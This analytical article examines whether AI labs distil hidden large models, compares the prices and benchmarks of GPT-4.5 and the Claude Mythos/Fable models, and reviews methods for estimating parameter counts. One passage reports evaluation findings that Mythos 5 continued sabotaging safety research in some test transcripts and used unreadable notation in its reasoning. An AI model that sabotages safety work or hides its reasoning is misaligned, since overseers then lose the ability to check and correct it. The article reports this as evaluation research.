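GPT-4.5 was the hardest model to reconcile with Romero's view. He expected OpenAI to hide models like it, but OpenAI sold it, at a price Fortune (2025) put at 15 to 30 times that of GPT-4o.

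The GPT-5 released to customers in August also did not fit Romero's theory. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presents it as a system that answers some questions quickly and thinks longer about others. According to Epoch AI, it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and SemiAnalysis later wrote that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o. Ten days after GPT-5's release, Romero himself described it in The Algorithmic Bridge as a product meant to cut costs and "allegedly smaller" than GPT-4o.

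Just before that release, Romero wrote in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5* that he had been right except about the teacher model's name. He relied on *Inside OpenAI’s Rocky Path to GPT-5*, which The Information had published about a week earlier. According to his summary, OpenAI had distilled the original o3 from a larger, unnamed model. He also wrote that OpenAI had tried to build a large reasoning model to sell as GPT-5, but was disappointed with the result and released it as GPT-4.5 instead.

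If the summary is accurate, the report supports the general idea of a larger internal teacher better than anything Romero had in January. It is consistent with the claim that o3 started from GPT-4o, since a student can start from one model and learn from another. But it doesn't establish how long the teacher stayed unreleased. The teacher could have been Orion, which had finished its first round of training three months before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and was available to the public by February 2025. That is a guess based on the dates, and the teacher may equally have been a model OpenAI never sold.

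Gwern's view held up somewhat better. OpenAI (2025) called o3 and o4-mini its smartest models to date when it released them, so it clearly hadn't stopped selling strong reasoning models. But according to Romero's summary, the o3 that customers got was weaker than the version OpenAI had shown in December, because training it to chat had reduced its ability somewhat. Forward Future lists synthetic data and how it "powered GPT-5" among the topics of an interview with OpenAI's Mark Chen. That fits Gwern's mechanism, but the data could also have come from an older, publicly available model.

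### When to believe such a report

Bloomberg's November 2024 story offers a rare chance to check unnamed sources, because much of it was about a model that was later released. Its sources said that OpenAI had a large model called Orion, that it was a smaller step forward than GPT-4 had been, and that it would probably not come out until early 2025. In February 2025 Altman wrote that the next release would be GPT-4.5, "the model we called Orion internally" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and it went on sale 15 days later. Bloomberg's sources on Opus were presumably different people, but its accurate reporting on Orion is a reason to give its Opus reporting some trust too. In two years, no one has similarly confirmed SemiAnalysis's claim that Opus was used to train Sonnet.

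A named source is better than an unnamed one, mostly because readers can judge what the person knew and wanted. But executives are much more reliable about what they have trained than about what they will sell. In the same February post, Altman said that OpenAI would no longer release o3 as a separate model, but it did so two months later. Amodei planned to release 3.5 Opus, but Anthropic never did, although it sold later Opus models, including the one covered in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (Forlini, 2026).

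Internal documents are better still, especially those not written to win an argument. Anthropic's leaked drafts about Claude Mythos are much stronger evidence about cost than anything available on 3.5 Opus. A comparable document for 3.5 Opus would be a record of which models wrote and scored the October Sonnet's training data, or a memo comparing the cost of serving Opus with the sales Anthropic expected.

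The claim that Claude 3.5 Opus taught smaller models comes from a single report, by SemiAnalysis. Many people read it in Romero, who got it from SemiAnalysis. Bloomberg's story is separate evidence that Anthropic trained a 3.5 Opus and found it expensive for what it could do, but not that the model taught others. The claim is plausible, because a lab with a finished large model has good reason to use it, but one unsourced passage isn't enough to establish it.

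Amodei's denial would have been stronger evidence if he had addressed the exact claim by saying that no larger model wrote training text for the October 2024 Sonnet or scored its answers.

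## Two large models that were sold: GPT-4.5 and Claude Mythos

Labs sometimes sell their largest models. OpenAI sold one, GPT-4.5, in 2025, but withdrew it from developers within five months. Anthropic put its Mythos class on general sale in June 2026 and was still selling it in November, at a lower price. Neither company has published a parameter count, but OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "our largest and best model for chat yet", and Anthropic's leaked drafts described Mythos as very expensive to serve. Because both were sold, readers can use their public prices and test scores to judge what the extra size was worth.

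### What GPT-4.5 cost and what it could do

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, as a "research preview". ChatGPT Pro subscribers and developers using the API got access that day, and OpenAI planned to add the other paid ChatGPT plans over the next two weeks. The table compares its price with those of OpenAI's earlier models, as listed in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
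|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | $30.00 | $60.00 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | $10.00 | $30.00 |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | $75.00 | $150.00 |

GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 15 times as much for output. Its price would have stood out less in 2023, when a version of GPT-4 for longer prompts cost $60 per million tokens of input and $120 per million tokens of output, but developers had since got used to prices a tenth as high.

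OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), calls the model "very large and compute-intensive" and says the company is "evaluating whether to continue serving it in the API long-term". The post compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small model that, unlike GPT-4.5, reasons at length before it answers.

| Test | Kind of task | GPT-4.5 (%) | GPT-4o (%) | o3-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
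| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 62.5 | 38.2 | 15.0 |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 71.4 | 53.6 | 79.7 |
| AIME'24 | Competition mathematics | 36.7 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 38.0 | 30.7 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | Paid freelance software jobs | 32.6 | 23.3 | 10.8 |

The clearest benefit was in factual recall. GPT-4.5's accuracy on SimpleQA was 24 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's and four times o3-mini's. It gave wrong answers to 37 percent of the questions, compared with 62 percent for GPT-4o and 80 percent for o3-mini. Size may not explain all of this, since GPT-4.5 was also trained with newer methods than GPT-4o, but reasoning training clearly didn't give o3-mini the facts it lacked.

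GPT-4.5 solved four times as many math problems as GPT-4o, but less than half as many as the much smaller o3-mini. Reasoning training had helped the small model more than a great deal of extra pretraining had helped the large one. In coding, o3-mini was far better at fixing bugs in SWE-bench, but GPT-4.5 earned more on the freelance jobs in SWE-Lancer, a notional $186,125 compared with $89,625.

OpenAI also claimed improvements that are harder to measure, such as better writing and a better sense of what users want. Its testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's in 57 to 63 percent of comparisons, depending on the kind of question. According to Interconnects, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran public polls on samples of the two models' writing, and most people preferred GPT-4o's. Customers paying 15 times as much for GPT-4.5 probably hoped for a more obvious improvement.

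At these prices, a smaller model could also reason at length and still cost less than GPT-4.5. A 1,000-token answer from GPT-4.5 cost 15 cents, which would buy 15,000 tokens at GPT-4o's rate. If a model at that rate wrote ten tokens of reasoning for every token it showed the user, the ratio in Erdil's example, a 1,000-token answer would cost 11 cents, including the reasoning.

### The withdrawal

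According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told developers on April 14, 2025, less than seven weeks after launching GPT-4.5, that it would remove the model from the API, and it did so on July 14. As a replacement, it recommended GPT-4.1, which it had launched on the day of the notice.

Developers quoted OpenAI's messages in a thread on the company's forum, *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025). In one email, OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-4.5 on several benchmarks and was faster and cheaper. In a later one, it suggested GPT-4.1 again but added that it was "not a replacement". OpenAI said it was withdrawing GPT-4.5 as part of balancing support for current models with "the development of next-generation models". It presumably wanted the computing power for something else, although it didn't say so directly.

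Several developers in the thread called GPT-4.5 the best model they had used, and some asked OpenAI to raise the price instead of removing it. People who post in such a thread are likely to be the ones who would miss the model most. One developer was too optimistic in arguing that keeping a couple of machines on standby would cost next to nothing. Each token costs far more on a lightly used machine, and the loyal customers would have had to pay for most of the idle time as well as their own tokens.

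GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT after OpenAI withdrew it from the API. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat (2025) that subscribers could still choose it from a menu and that the company had no plans to change this. By May 2026 only paying users could select it, through the model settings. OpenAI then announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on June 27, 2026, as one of several "older models with limited usage". GPT-4.5 was available through the API for four and a half months and in ChatGPT for sixteen. OpenAI could evidently afford to serve it to some people for over a year, so its size didn't rule out running it as a product.

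Expensive models aren't always withdrawn early. OpenAI kept a version of the original GPT-4 in the API until October 2026, about three and a half years after launch. Developers had nothing as good to switch to when GPT-4 came out, but by the time GPT-4.5 was released, they could already buy reasoning models that did better at mathematics and many coding tasks.

### Whether GPT-4.5 taught other models

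In its launch post for GPT-4.5, OpenAI says it had developed ways to train larger models "with data derived from smaller models", and that these had improved the model's conversation and grasp of nuance. This is the reverse of a large model teaching smaller ones, and OpenAI doesn't describe GPT-4.5 as a teacher in that post or in its withdrawal notices.

A small model can be a useful teacher for a large one because researchers can adjust and test it much more quickly. They can try many versions until its manner is right, then use its answers as examples for the large model, which already knows more facts. It is therefore impossible to tell which model is bigger just from which one taught the other, and a lab can use each model's output to train the other.

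VentureBeat reports that OpenAI promised to carry what it had learned from GPT-4.5 into later models, particularly in creativity and writing. This is the closest OpenAI comes in these sources to calling GPT-4.5 a teacher. It could have kept the promise by training later models on GPT-4.5's answers, reusing GPT-4.5's training methods, or studying what users liked. One developer in the forum thread wrote that OpenAI had been giving away $75 worth of GPT-4.5 tokens a day to collect prompts and good answers. If so, OpenAI could have used that material to train other models, though the post doesn't establish that it did.

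Interconnects makes stronger claims, but they are guesses rather than reporting. It suggests that OpenAI had finished GPT-4.5 long before the release and had been using it internally to train other models. It also suggests that the latest GPT-4o was probably distilled from GPT-4.5, and that a future o4 could be distilled from a reasoning model built on it. The timing makes some of this possible, since Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had finished the first round of training five months before the release. But the argument rests mostly on labs' general practice of distilling from their best model.

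A lab can also use a large model as the starting point for its next product instead of as a teacher. OpenAI expected this use too, writing that models like GPT-4.5 would be "an even stronger foundation for reasoning". SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI's next few flagships still used GPT-4o as their base. In a January 2026 article, it attributed 18 months of improvement only to post-training and more reinforcement learning.

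SemiAnalysis gives no source for this claim, as with its report on Claude 3.5 Opus, but the economics make it plausible. In reinforcement learning, a model must make an enormous number of attempts at each kind of task. If OpenAI's prices roughly reflected its costs, one attempt by GPT-4.5 took as much computing power as about 15 attempts of the same length by GPT-4o. A lab that was short of chips might well have chosen the smaller model, even if the larger one learned more from each attempt.

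If SemiAnalysis is right, GPT-4.5 wasn't the base of GPT-5, but it could still have generated or scored some of GPT-5's training examples. OpenAI had GPT-4.5 for months and had good reasons to use it, so it probably used it to help train at least one other model. Which products were trained this way, and how much they improved as a result, is still guesswork.

### How Mythos became cheaper

Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, citing the danger of misuse. In June it launched a successor under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to the same group, and Claude Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, went on sale to everyone.

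Anthropic said Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost "less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview", so the Preview must have cost more than $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens. The table compares the Mythos class with Opus, the tier below it.

| Model | Released (2026) | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to selected organisations | over $20 | over $100 |
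| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | $8 | $40 |

Anthropic told users of the Preview to expect Mythos 5 to be "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than, Mythos Preview in most cases", so the price of that level of ability had more than halved in about two months. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 did far better in cyberattack tests than Claude Opus 4.8, then the best Opus model, but only modestly better than the Preview.

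The price cut fits the plan in Anthropic's leaked drafts to make Mythos more efficient before a general release, but the launch announcement doesn't give the cost of serving either model. Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to run much the same model, or it may have accepted a smaller profit on each token. Fable 5 may also be a smaller model trained on the answers of the Preview, which the general public never used. The prices and scores are compatible with this last explanation, but no evidence specifically supports it.

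Anthropic took Fable 5 off the market on June 12, after the US government imposed temporary export controls on it, and brought it back on June 30 with stronger security, according to Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5 with feature that lets users toggle between* (2026). Amazon researchers had reported that they could bypass its safeguards. The withdrawal was unrelated to the cost of serving the model, so a gap in availability isn't good evidence that a lab couldn't afford to run a model.

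However, customers complained about cost. Fortune reports that Fable 5 used so many tokens per task that some businesses exhausted their budgets or ran up large bills. Most subscription plans also excluded it in July, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

Both problems had eased by November. Anthropic included Fable 5.2 in its Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans and cut the price per token by a fifth, which suggests it had found more computing power or a cheaper way to serve the model, perhaps both. Interconnects had expected GPT-4.5's price to fall as GPT-4's had, partly because newer chips had more memory for large models, but OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from the API before that happened.

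### How close Opus 5 came

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, about six weeks after Fable 5, at the same price as Opus 4.8. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic writes that the model "comes close to the frontier intelligence of Claude Fable 5 at half the price". The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* describes the release as a response to price pressure from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and from Chinese competitors.

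The scores below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

| Test | Kind of task | Opus 4.8 (%) | Opus 5 (%) | Fable 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Changes to real software | 69.2 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 49.8 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 55.7 | 70.6 | 66.1 |
| AutomationBench | Business tasks | 17.0 | 26.0 | 17.4 |
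| HealthBench Professional | Medical questions | 57.4 | 59.8 | 66.0 (Mythos 5) |

Opus 5 roughly matched Fable 5 on the first two tests and beat it on the next two. On Anthropic's index of ability, which combines many tests, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error.

Fable 5's safeguards lowered some of its scores by passing requests to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own run of FrontierBench, a set of science and engineering tasks, this happened in 26 percent of Fable 5's attempts and 4 percent of Opus 5's. Opus 5 scored 44.4 percent and Fable 5 scored 33.7 percent, but Opus 4.8 produced part of Fable 5's result. Customers got the same mixture, so the scores fairly compare what customers used, but they are weaker evidence of which underlying model is more capable.

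The saving also varied from task to task. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Opus 5 scored 61 and Fable 5 scored 60, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5 cost about a quarter less per task, $2.03 against $2.75. Since its tokens were half the price, it must have used roughly one and a half times as many. On CursorBench, a coding test, Opus 5 scored 70 percent and Fable 5 scored 70.5 percent, but Opus 5 cost about half as much per task, $8.23 against $17.32.

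Opus 5 was weaker at recalling facts. Anthropic tested this with AA-Omniscience, in which a model answers questions on 41 topics without searching the web. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5, at its launch, had beaten every other model on the test's accuracy score. When Anthropic subtracted wrong answers from right ones, Opus 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models. It got more questions right than Opus 4.8, but it also made up more answers. A year earlier, GPT-4.5's largest advantage over a small reasoning model had also been in recalling facts.

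An early version of Opus 5 also did worse than Mythos 5 on a long, open-ended experiment. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a campaign and design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to its near-identical sibling. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Opus 5 tried twice and got stuck checking its own work both times. One attempt produced 17 unranked designs after the model gave up on telling the two proteins apart. The other produced no designs, and the model output nothing for its last eight hours.

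Three runs are too few to measure the gap, and Anthropic may have improved Opus 5 before releasing it. But the experiment was one of Anthropic's reasons for judging Mythos 5 the stronger model in biology. Opus 5 did as well or slightly better on shorter automated tests, so a customer who looked only at those tests would have missed the difference.

### Was Opus 5 distilled from a Mythos model?

Opus 5 looked like what a lab would get by distilling its best model into a cheaper one, and some people concluded that Anthropic had done that. 0dev's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 5 with Distilled Fable-Level Performance*, an anonymous post, credits the model's performance to Anthropic's "advanced model distillation techniques". The newsletter Roo says instead that Opus 5 is "not Mythos-derived". Neither gives a source.

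Anthropic doesn't mention distillation in its announcement. The *System Card* lists the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models", but doesn't name those models. So Opus 5 was distilled in the loose sense of the word. The other models could have included Mythos Preview, but they could also have been older Opus models, or small ones that rewrote web pages.

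Based on the dates, Anthropic could have used Mythos as a teacher for Opus 5. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, and Anthropic had been testing Mythos since at least March. An outside company would have had much less time because it would have had to wait for the launch. On July 22 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot AI had built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Braden Hancock, a researcher at Laude Institute, objected that Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, too short a time to collect the data, train a model and release it.

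Anthropic certainly used Mythos models to examine Opus 5. For example, Mythos 5 scored the transcripts in an audit of Opus 5's behaviour, and an instance of Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the *System Card*. These were tests of a nearly finished model. But a model that can score thousands of transcripts for an audit can also score them during training, as a reward model, so the practical obstacles to using Mythos 5 this way would have been small.

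The two models' abilities are harder to interpret. Opus 5 was close to Fable 5 in reasoning and coding but behind in factual recall. Tang and Yang found the same pattern in student models after on-policy distillation, but any smaller model that had good reinforcement learning would probably show it too. In 2025, for example, o3-mini reasoned far better than GPT-4.5 but knew far fewer facts, and that difference can be explained without a hidden teacher.

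One customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement, apparently the coding company Cursor, said that Opus 5 had "many of the same behaviors" as Fable 5. One would expect this if Opus 5 were a student of Fable 5, but also of any two Anthropic models, because the company trains all of them towards the same written account of how Claude should behave.

Some differences between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are also weak evidence against close imitation. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave several models transcripts in which an AI agent had already begun to sabotage safety research, and measured how often each one continued the sabotage. Mythos 5 did so in 13.6 percent of cases and Opus 5 in 0.1 percent. Anthropic also found dense, unreadable notation in Mythos 5's reasoning during training, but not in Opus 5's.

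A student model trained extensively on Mythos 5's reasoning might have picked up some of this behavior. But Anthropic could have filtered the training text or removed the behavior later. The teacher could also have been the Preview, which continued the sabotage in only 1.7 percent of cases.

A Mythos-class model probably wrote or scored at least some of Opus 5's training data. Anthropic had such a model at the right time, used synthetic data, and has said that leading labs routinely distil their own models. There is no good evidence for the much stronger claim that distillation brought Opus 5 up to Fable 5's level. Anthropic could have got much of the improvement from better reinforcement learning, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o.

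Even if Opus 5 had a Mythos teacher, that teacher wasn't a model Anthropic built for training and kept hidden. Selected customers had the Preview from April, and anyone could buy Fable 5 by the time Opus 5 came out.

### When the larger model is worth its price

A customer choosing between a large model and a small one should compare the cost of a finished job, not the cost of a token. Suppose that the small model charges 1 unit for each attempt and succeeds with probability p, and the large one charges r units and succeeds with probability P. Suppose also that a person has to check every attempt, at a cost of h. If the customer keeps trying until one attempt succeeds, the average cost is (1 + h)/p with the small model and (r + h)/P with the large one. When the large model succeeds more often, it is the cheaper choice if

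h > (rp − P)/(P − p)

The table applies this to GPT-4.5 and Fable 5.2, using scores published by OpenAI and Anthropic as success rates. The calculation assumes that both models use the same number of tokens. For GPT-4.5, r is the ratio of output prices.

| Larger and smaller model | Test | Success (%) | r | Larger model is cheaper if checking costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified | 38.0 and 30.7 | 15 | 58 times GPT-4o's fee |
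| Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | AutomationBench | 51.4 and 42.5 | 2 | 3.8 times Opus 5.5's fee |
| Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Remote Labor Index | 41.3 and 21.3 | 2 | 0.07 times Opus 5.5's fee |

GPT-4o was cheap enough that 58 times its price was still a small amount. If a GPT-4o attempt cost 10 cents, GPT-4.5 would have been the better choice whenever checking took more than $5.80 of a programmer's time, or a few minutes. GPT-4.5 could therefore have justified its price against GPT-4o for many professional uses. It couldn't justify its price against o3-mini, however much checking cost, because o3-mini was much cheaper and solved more of the same problems (61 percent).

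GPT-4.5's main commercial problem was probably that it was very large but did not reason before answering, when OpenAI was already selling small models that did. It was still better at recalling facts and, for many users, at conversation. But a search engine can supply many facts, and few businesses will pay 15 times as much for a better tone.

*Behold Mythos!* notes that Fable 5 reasons before every answer, so its customers didn't have to choose between size and reasoning. It also cost only twice as much as the Opus model below it. On the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects, Fable 5.2 succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 5.5. That nearly offset the higher price, even without counting the time wasted on failures. Its lead on AutomationBench was smaller, so the upgrade would save money only if a business spent several times the model's fee on checking.

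A larger model's lead can also disappear quickly. In the comparison Anthropic published with Fable 5.2, the cheaper Opus 5.5 beats the previous Mythos-class models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on every measure but one, where it trails by 0.3 points. Fable 5.1, at $10 and $50, cost two and a half times as much as Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 then regained the lead on all but one measure.

Anthropic therefore has to keep retraining the larger tier if it wants customers to go on paying extra for it. The company recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work, and using Fable 5.2 for ambitious technical projects where accuracy matters most.

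## Estimating model sizes from price, speed and factual recall

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter counts for the models they sell, so any claim that one of these models is small is an estimate. People who suspect that a lab used a larger, hidden model to train a new one often infer this because the new model seems smaller than its predecessor but performs better. They estimate size from a model's price and speed, the obscure facts it can recall, or the memory of the chips that run it.

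### Price and speed

The largest models grew from 117 million parameters (GPT-1) to 175 billion (GPT-3) and then to a reported 1.8 trillion (GPT-4). At that rate, models with nearly 10 trillion parameters would have appeared by the end of 2024. That December, Erdil argued that the leading models had instead become much smaller. The table shows his main evidence.

| Model | Output price, per million tokens | Output speed, tokens per second | Estimated parameters |
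|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | not given | 1.8 trillion |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | at most 55 | not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 | 400 billion |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | $10 | 100 to 150 | 200 billion |

Erdil estimated sizes from prices and speeds using Epoch AI's internal cost model. With Nvidia H200 chips priced at $3 an hour, it calculates how cheaply they could run GPT-4, or scaled-down copies of it, at different speeds. By this calculation, GPT-4o had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters, for OpenAI to serve it comfortably at more than 100 tokens a second and still make a profit. Erdil wrote that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion.

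Erdil's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain. A highly optimised system might have served even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price, but without any profit. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above its costs, so he inferred that Sonnet was much smaller than GPT-4. He also noticed that Sonnet hardly slowed down with prompts of 100,000 tokens, and settled on 400 billion parameters as a reasonable guess.

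Both estimates depend on a profit margin the labs keep secret. If a lab charges P and keeps a share g of it as margin, serving the model costs P(1 − g). For a given speed and type of chip, this cost rises very roughly in proportion to the model's size. If a 50 percent margin on GPT-4o's $10 price implied 200 billion parameters, other margins would imply very different sizes.

| Margin | Serving cost, per million tokens | Implied parameters |
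|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 | 400 billion |
| 50% | $5 | 200 billion |
| 75% | $2.50 | 100 billion |
| 90% | $1 | 40 billion |

Speed doesn't depend on the profit margin, but it does depend on things other than size. Having a model guess several tokens ahead and check them all in one pass can make it write about three times as fast without shrinking it. A model's design also affects its speed. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the wait before a reply begins grows with the square of the prompt's length for two GPT-5.6 models, but almost in proportion to the length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Comparing the two families by speed would therefore give different answers for short and long prompts.

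Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), shows how misleading price can be as a guide to model size. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. By the standard of December 2024, a model priced at $6 per million output tokens should have about 120 billion parameters. According to Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026), Musk has since indicated that Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion. Better chips and a small number of active parameters could explain much of the difference, and SpaceXAI may also accept a thin margin to win customers.

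### Did models grow again?

Erdil expected models to stop shrinking soon. He gave an 80 percent chance that most of the next generation, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. GPT-4.5 almost certainly did. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports Musk's claim that the planned Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4. If he is right, those two models were also larger than GPT-4. But Erdil had named GPT-5 as an example, and it was probably smaller than GPT-4 if SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. Too many model sizes are secret to say whether most of the generation was larger than GPT-4.

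OpenAI's experience with GPT-4.5 may have slowed the return to larger models. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called "Claude 3.6 Sonnet". He thought OpenAI would have seen this as "a big disaster".

By 2026 some models were clearly larger than GPT-4. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 3.5 trillion, according to TMTPost's Chinese-language article *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*. The article also repeats a rumour from before GPT-6's release that the model would have 10 trillion. Its figures for unpublished sizes deserve little trust, because it mistakenly calls Mythos 5 an OpenAI model.

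Growth has been uneven, though. Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, half the number Musk gave for Grok 4, and in July 2026 his company's next model was to have 2 trillion rather than 6 trillion. The research firm Omdia found that the parameter counts of frontier models had grown by only about 5 percent a year since 2021, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026). At that rate, model sizes would grow from 1.8 trillion parameters to only 2.3 trillion in five years. Erdil was right that models would grow again, but the growth was slower and less even than he expected. He also gave a 60 percent chance that sizes would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that next generation, which nobody can check until 2028.

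### Obscure facts

Another method estimates a model's size from its answers to factual questions instead of its price. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) starts from the idea that skills can be compressed but isolated facts can't. A model that has learned long division can divide numbers it has never seen, and better training can fit more such skills into the same parameters. But a model can't derive the year a small museum opened from other facts, so it has to store the year, which takes around nine bits if there are about 500 possibilities. Experiments suggest that models store 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter, so the number of obscure facts a model can recall sets a minimum for its size.

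Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, collected 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. Many ask for a founding year, or for a computer scientist's field and one example of their work. He set the levels by testing the questions on six models of increasing ability, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The fourth model answers a level-four question correctly, for example, but the third doesn't. None of the six could answer the level-seven questions. In the first version of the paper, a right answer scored one point, a wrong answer minus one, and "I don't know" zero.

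Li then tested 89 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line:

A = 0.147 log₁₀ N + 0.132

A is the average score across the seven levels, and N is the number of parameters in billions. Size explained 92 percent of the variation in scores. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 68.5 percent of the predictions were within a factor of two and 87.6 percent within a factor of three. Total parameters predicted the scores of mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters did, so the method estimates total size.

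Li ran the formula backwards to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. GPT-5.5 scored 0.719, which gives about 9.7 trillion parameters, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.680, which gives about 5.3 trillion. These figures spread quickly on social media. But they are very sensitive to small differences in score, since an extra 4.4 percentage points doubles the estimate. The largest open model in the fit had 1.6 trillion parameters, so Li's figure for GPT-5.5 required extending the line to six times that size.

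### What was wrong with the first estimates

Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran Li's code and found two serious problems. One was that the code raised negative scores on a level to zero, although Li's paper allowed them. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often when they don't know the answer. It made the line too flat, so each extra point corresponded to too large an increase in parameters. Ten extra percentage points multiplied the estimate by 4.8 with the zero floor and by 2.3 without it.

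The other problem was bad questions. Sturgeon and Chan flagged 131 of the 1,400, mostly hard ones. In 86 cases, the named researcher shared a name with at least one other established researcher. One question asked when the University of Oxford was founded, which could be dated to 1096, when there was teaching there, or to 1248, when it got its royal charter.

After they fixed both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They treated the drop as evidence that the method was unreliable, and did not present the new figure as the true size.

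Li agreed with much of this. He replied that his AI agent and Claude Code had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed the work. His estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters across 12 combinations of scoring rules and calibration models, and he concluded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". In a revised version, he cleaned up the questions and stopped penalising wrong answers. The table gives each version's estimates in trillions of parameters, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

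| Model | Li's first version | Sturgeon and Chan | Li's revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 (3.2–28.7) | 1.5 (0.3–8.3) | 4.7 (1.5–15.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 (1.8–15.6) | 1.4 (0.2–8.0) | 1.6 (0.5–5.1) |

If both later analyses are reasonable, GPT-5.5 could have between about 0.3 and 15 trillion parameters, and Opus 4.6 between 0.2 and 8 trillion.

A scoring rule that fits the open models well may still give poor estimates for closed ones. Li at first chose the rule that fitted the open models best. Removing the floor made the fit worse, which one reader of the critique raised as an objection. Sturgeon and Chan also tried a milder penalty of a quarter of a point. It fitted the open models slightly better than Li's rule, but its size estimates for the closed models seemed too low to them.

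Models with known sizes give a better idea of the errors. The figures below are in billions of parameters.

| Model | Actual size | Li's first version | Sturgeon and Chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 32 | 34 | 23 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 | 113 | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 589 | 564 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 424 | 760 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 | 3,121 | 680 |

The two DeepSeek models have the same number of parameters and differ mainly in their later training, yet each analysis gives them clearly different sizes. As another rough check, Musk puts both Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters. Li's first version estimated 2.1 and 3.2 trillion, a good result given that its other estimates for the largest known models were too high.

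Refusals can distort the estimates even more. Under the revised scoring, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 percent and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1 percent, which would imply that Sonnet 4 is more than 20 times smaller. More likely, Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4 to admit uncertainty, since Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85 percent of the level-five questions, compared with 15 percent for the older model.

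One of Li's findings held up in every test Sturgeon and Chan ran. Among models of the same size released between September 2023 and April 2026, newer ones were no better at recalling obscure facts, though they were much better at reasoning. The idea behind the method therefore seems sound, even if its estimates for closed models are poor.

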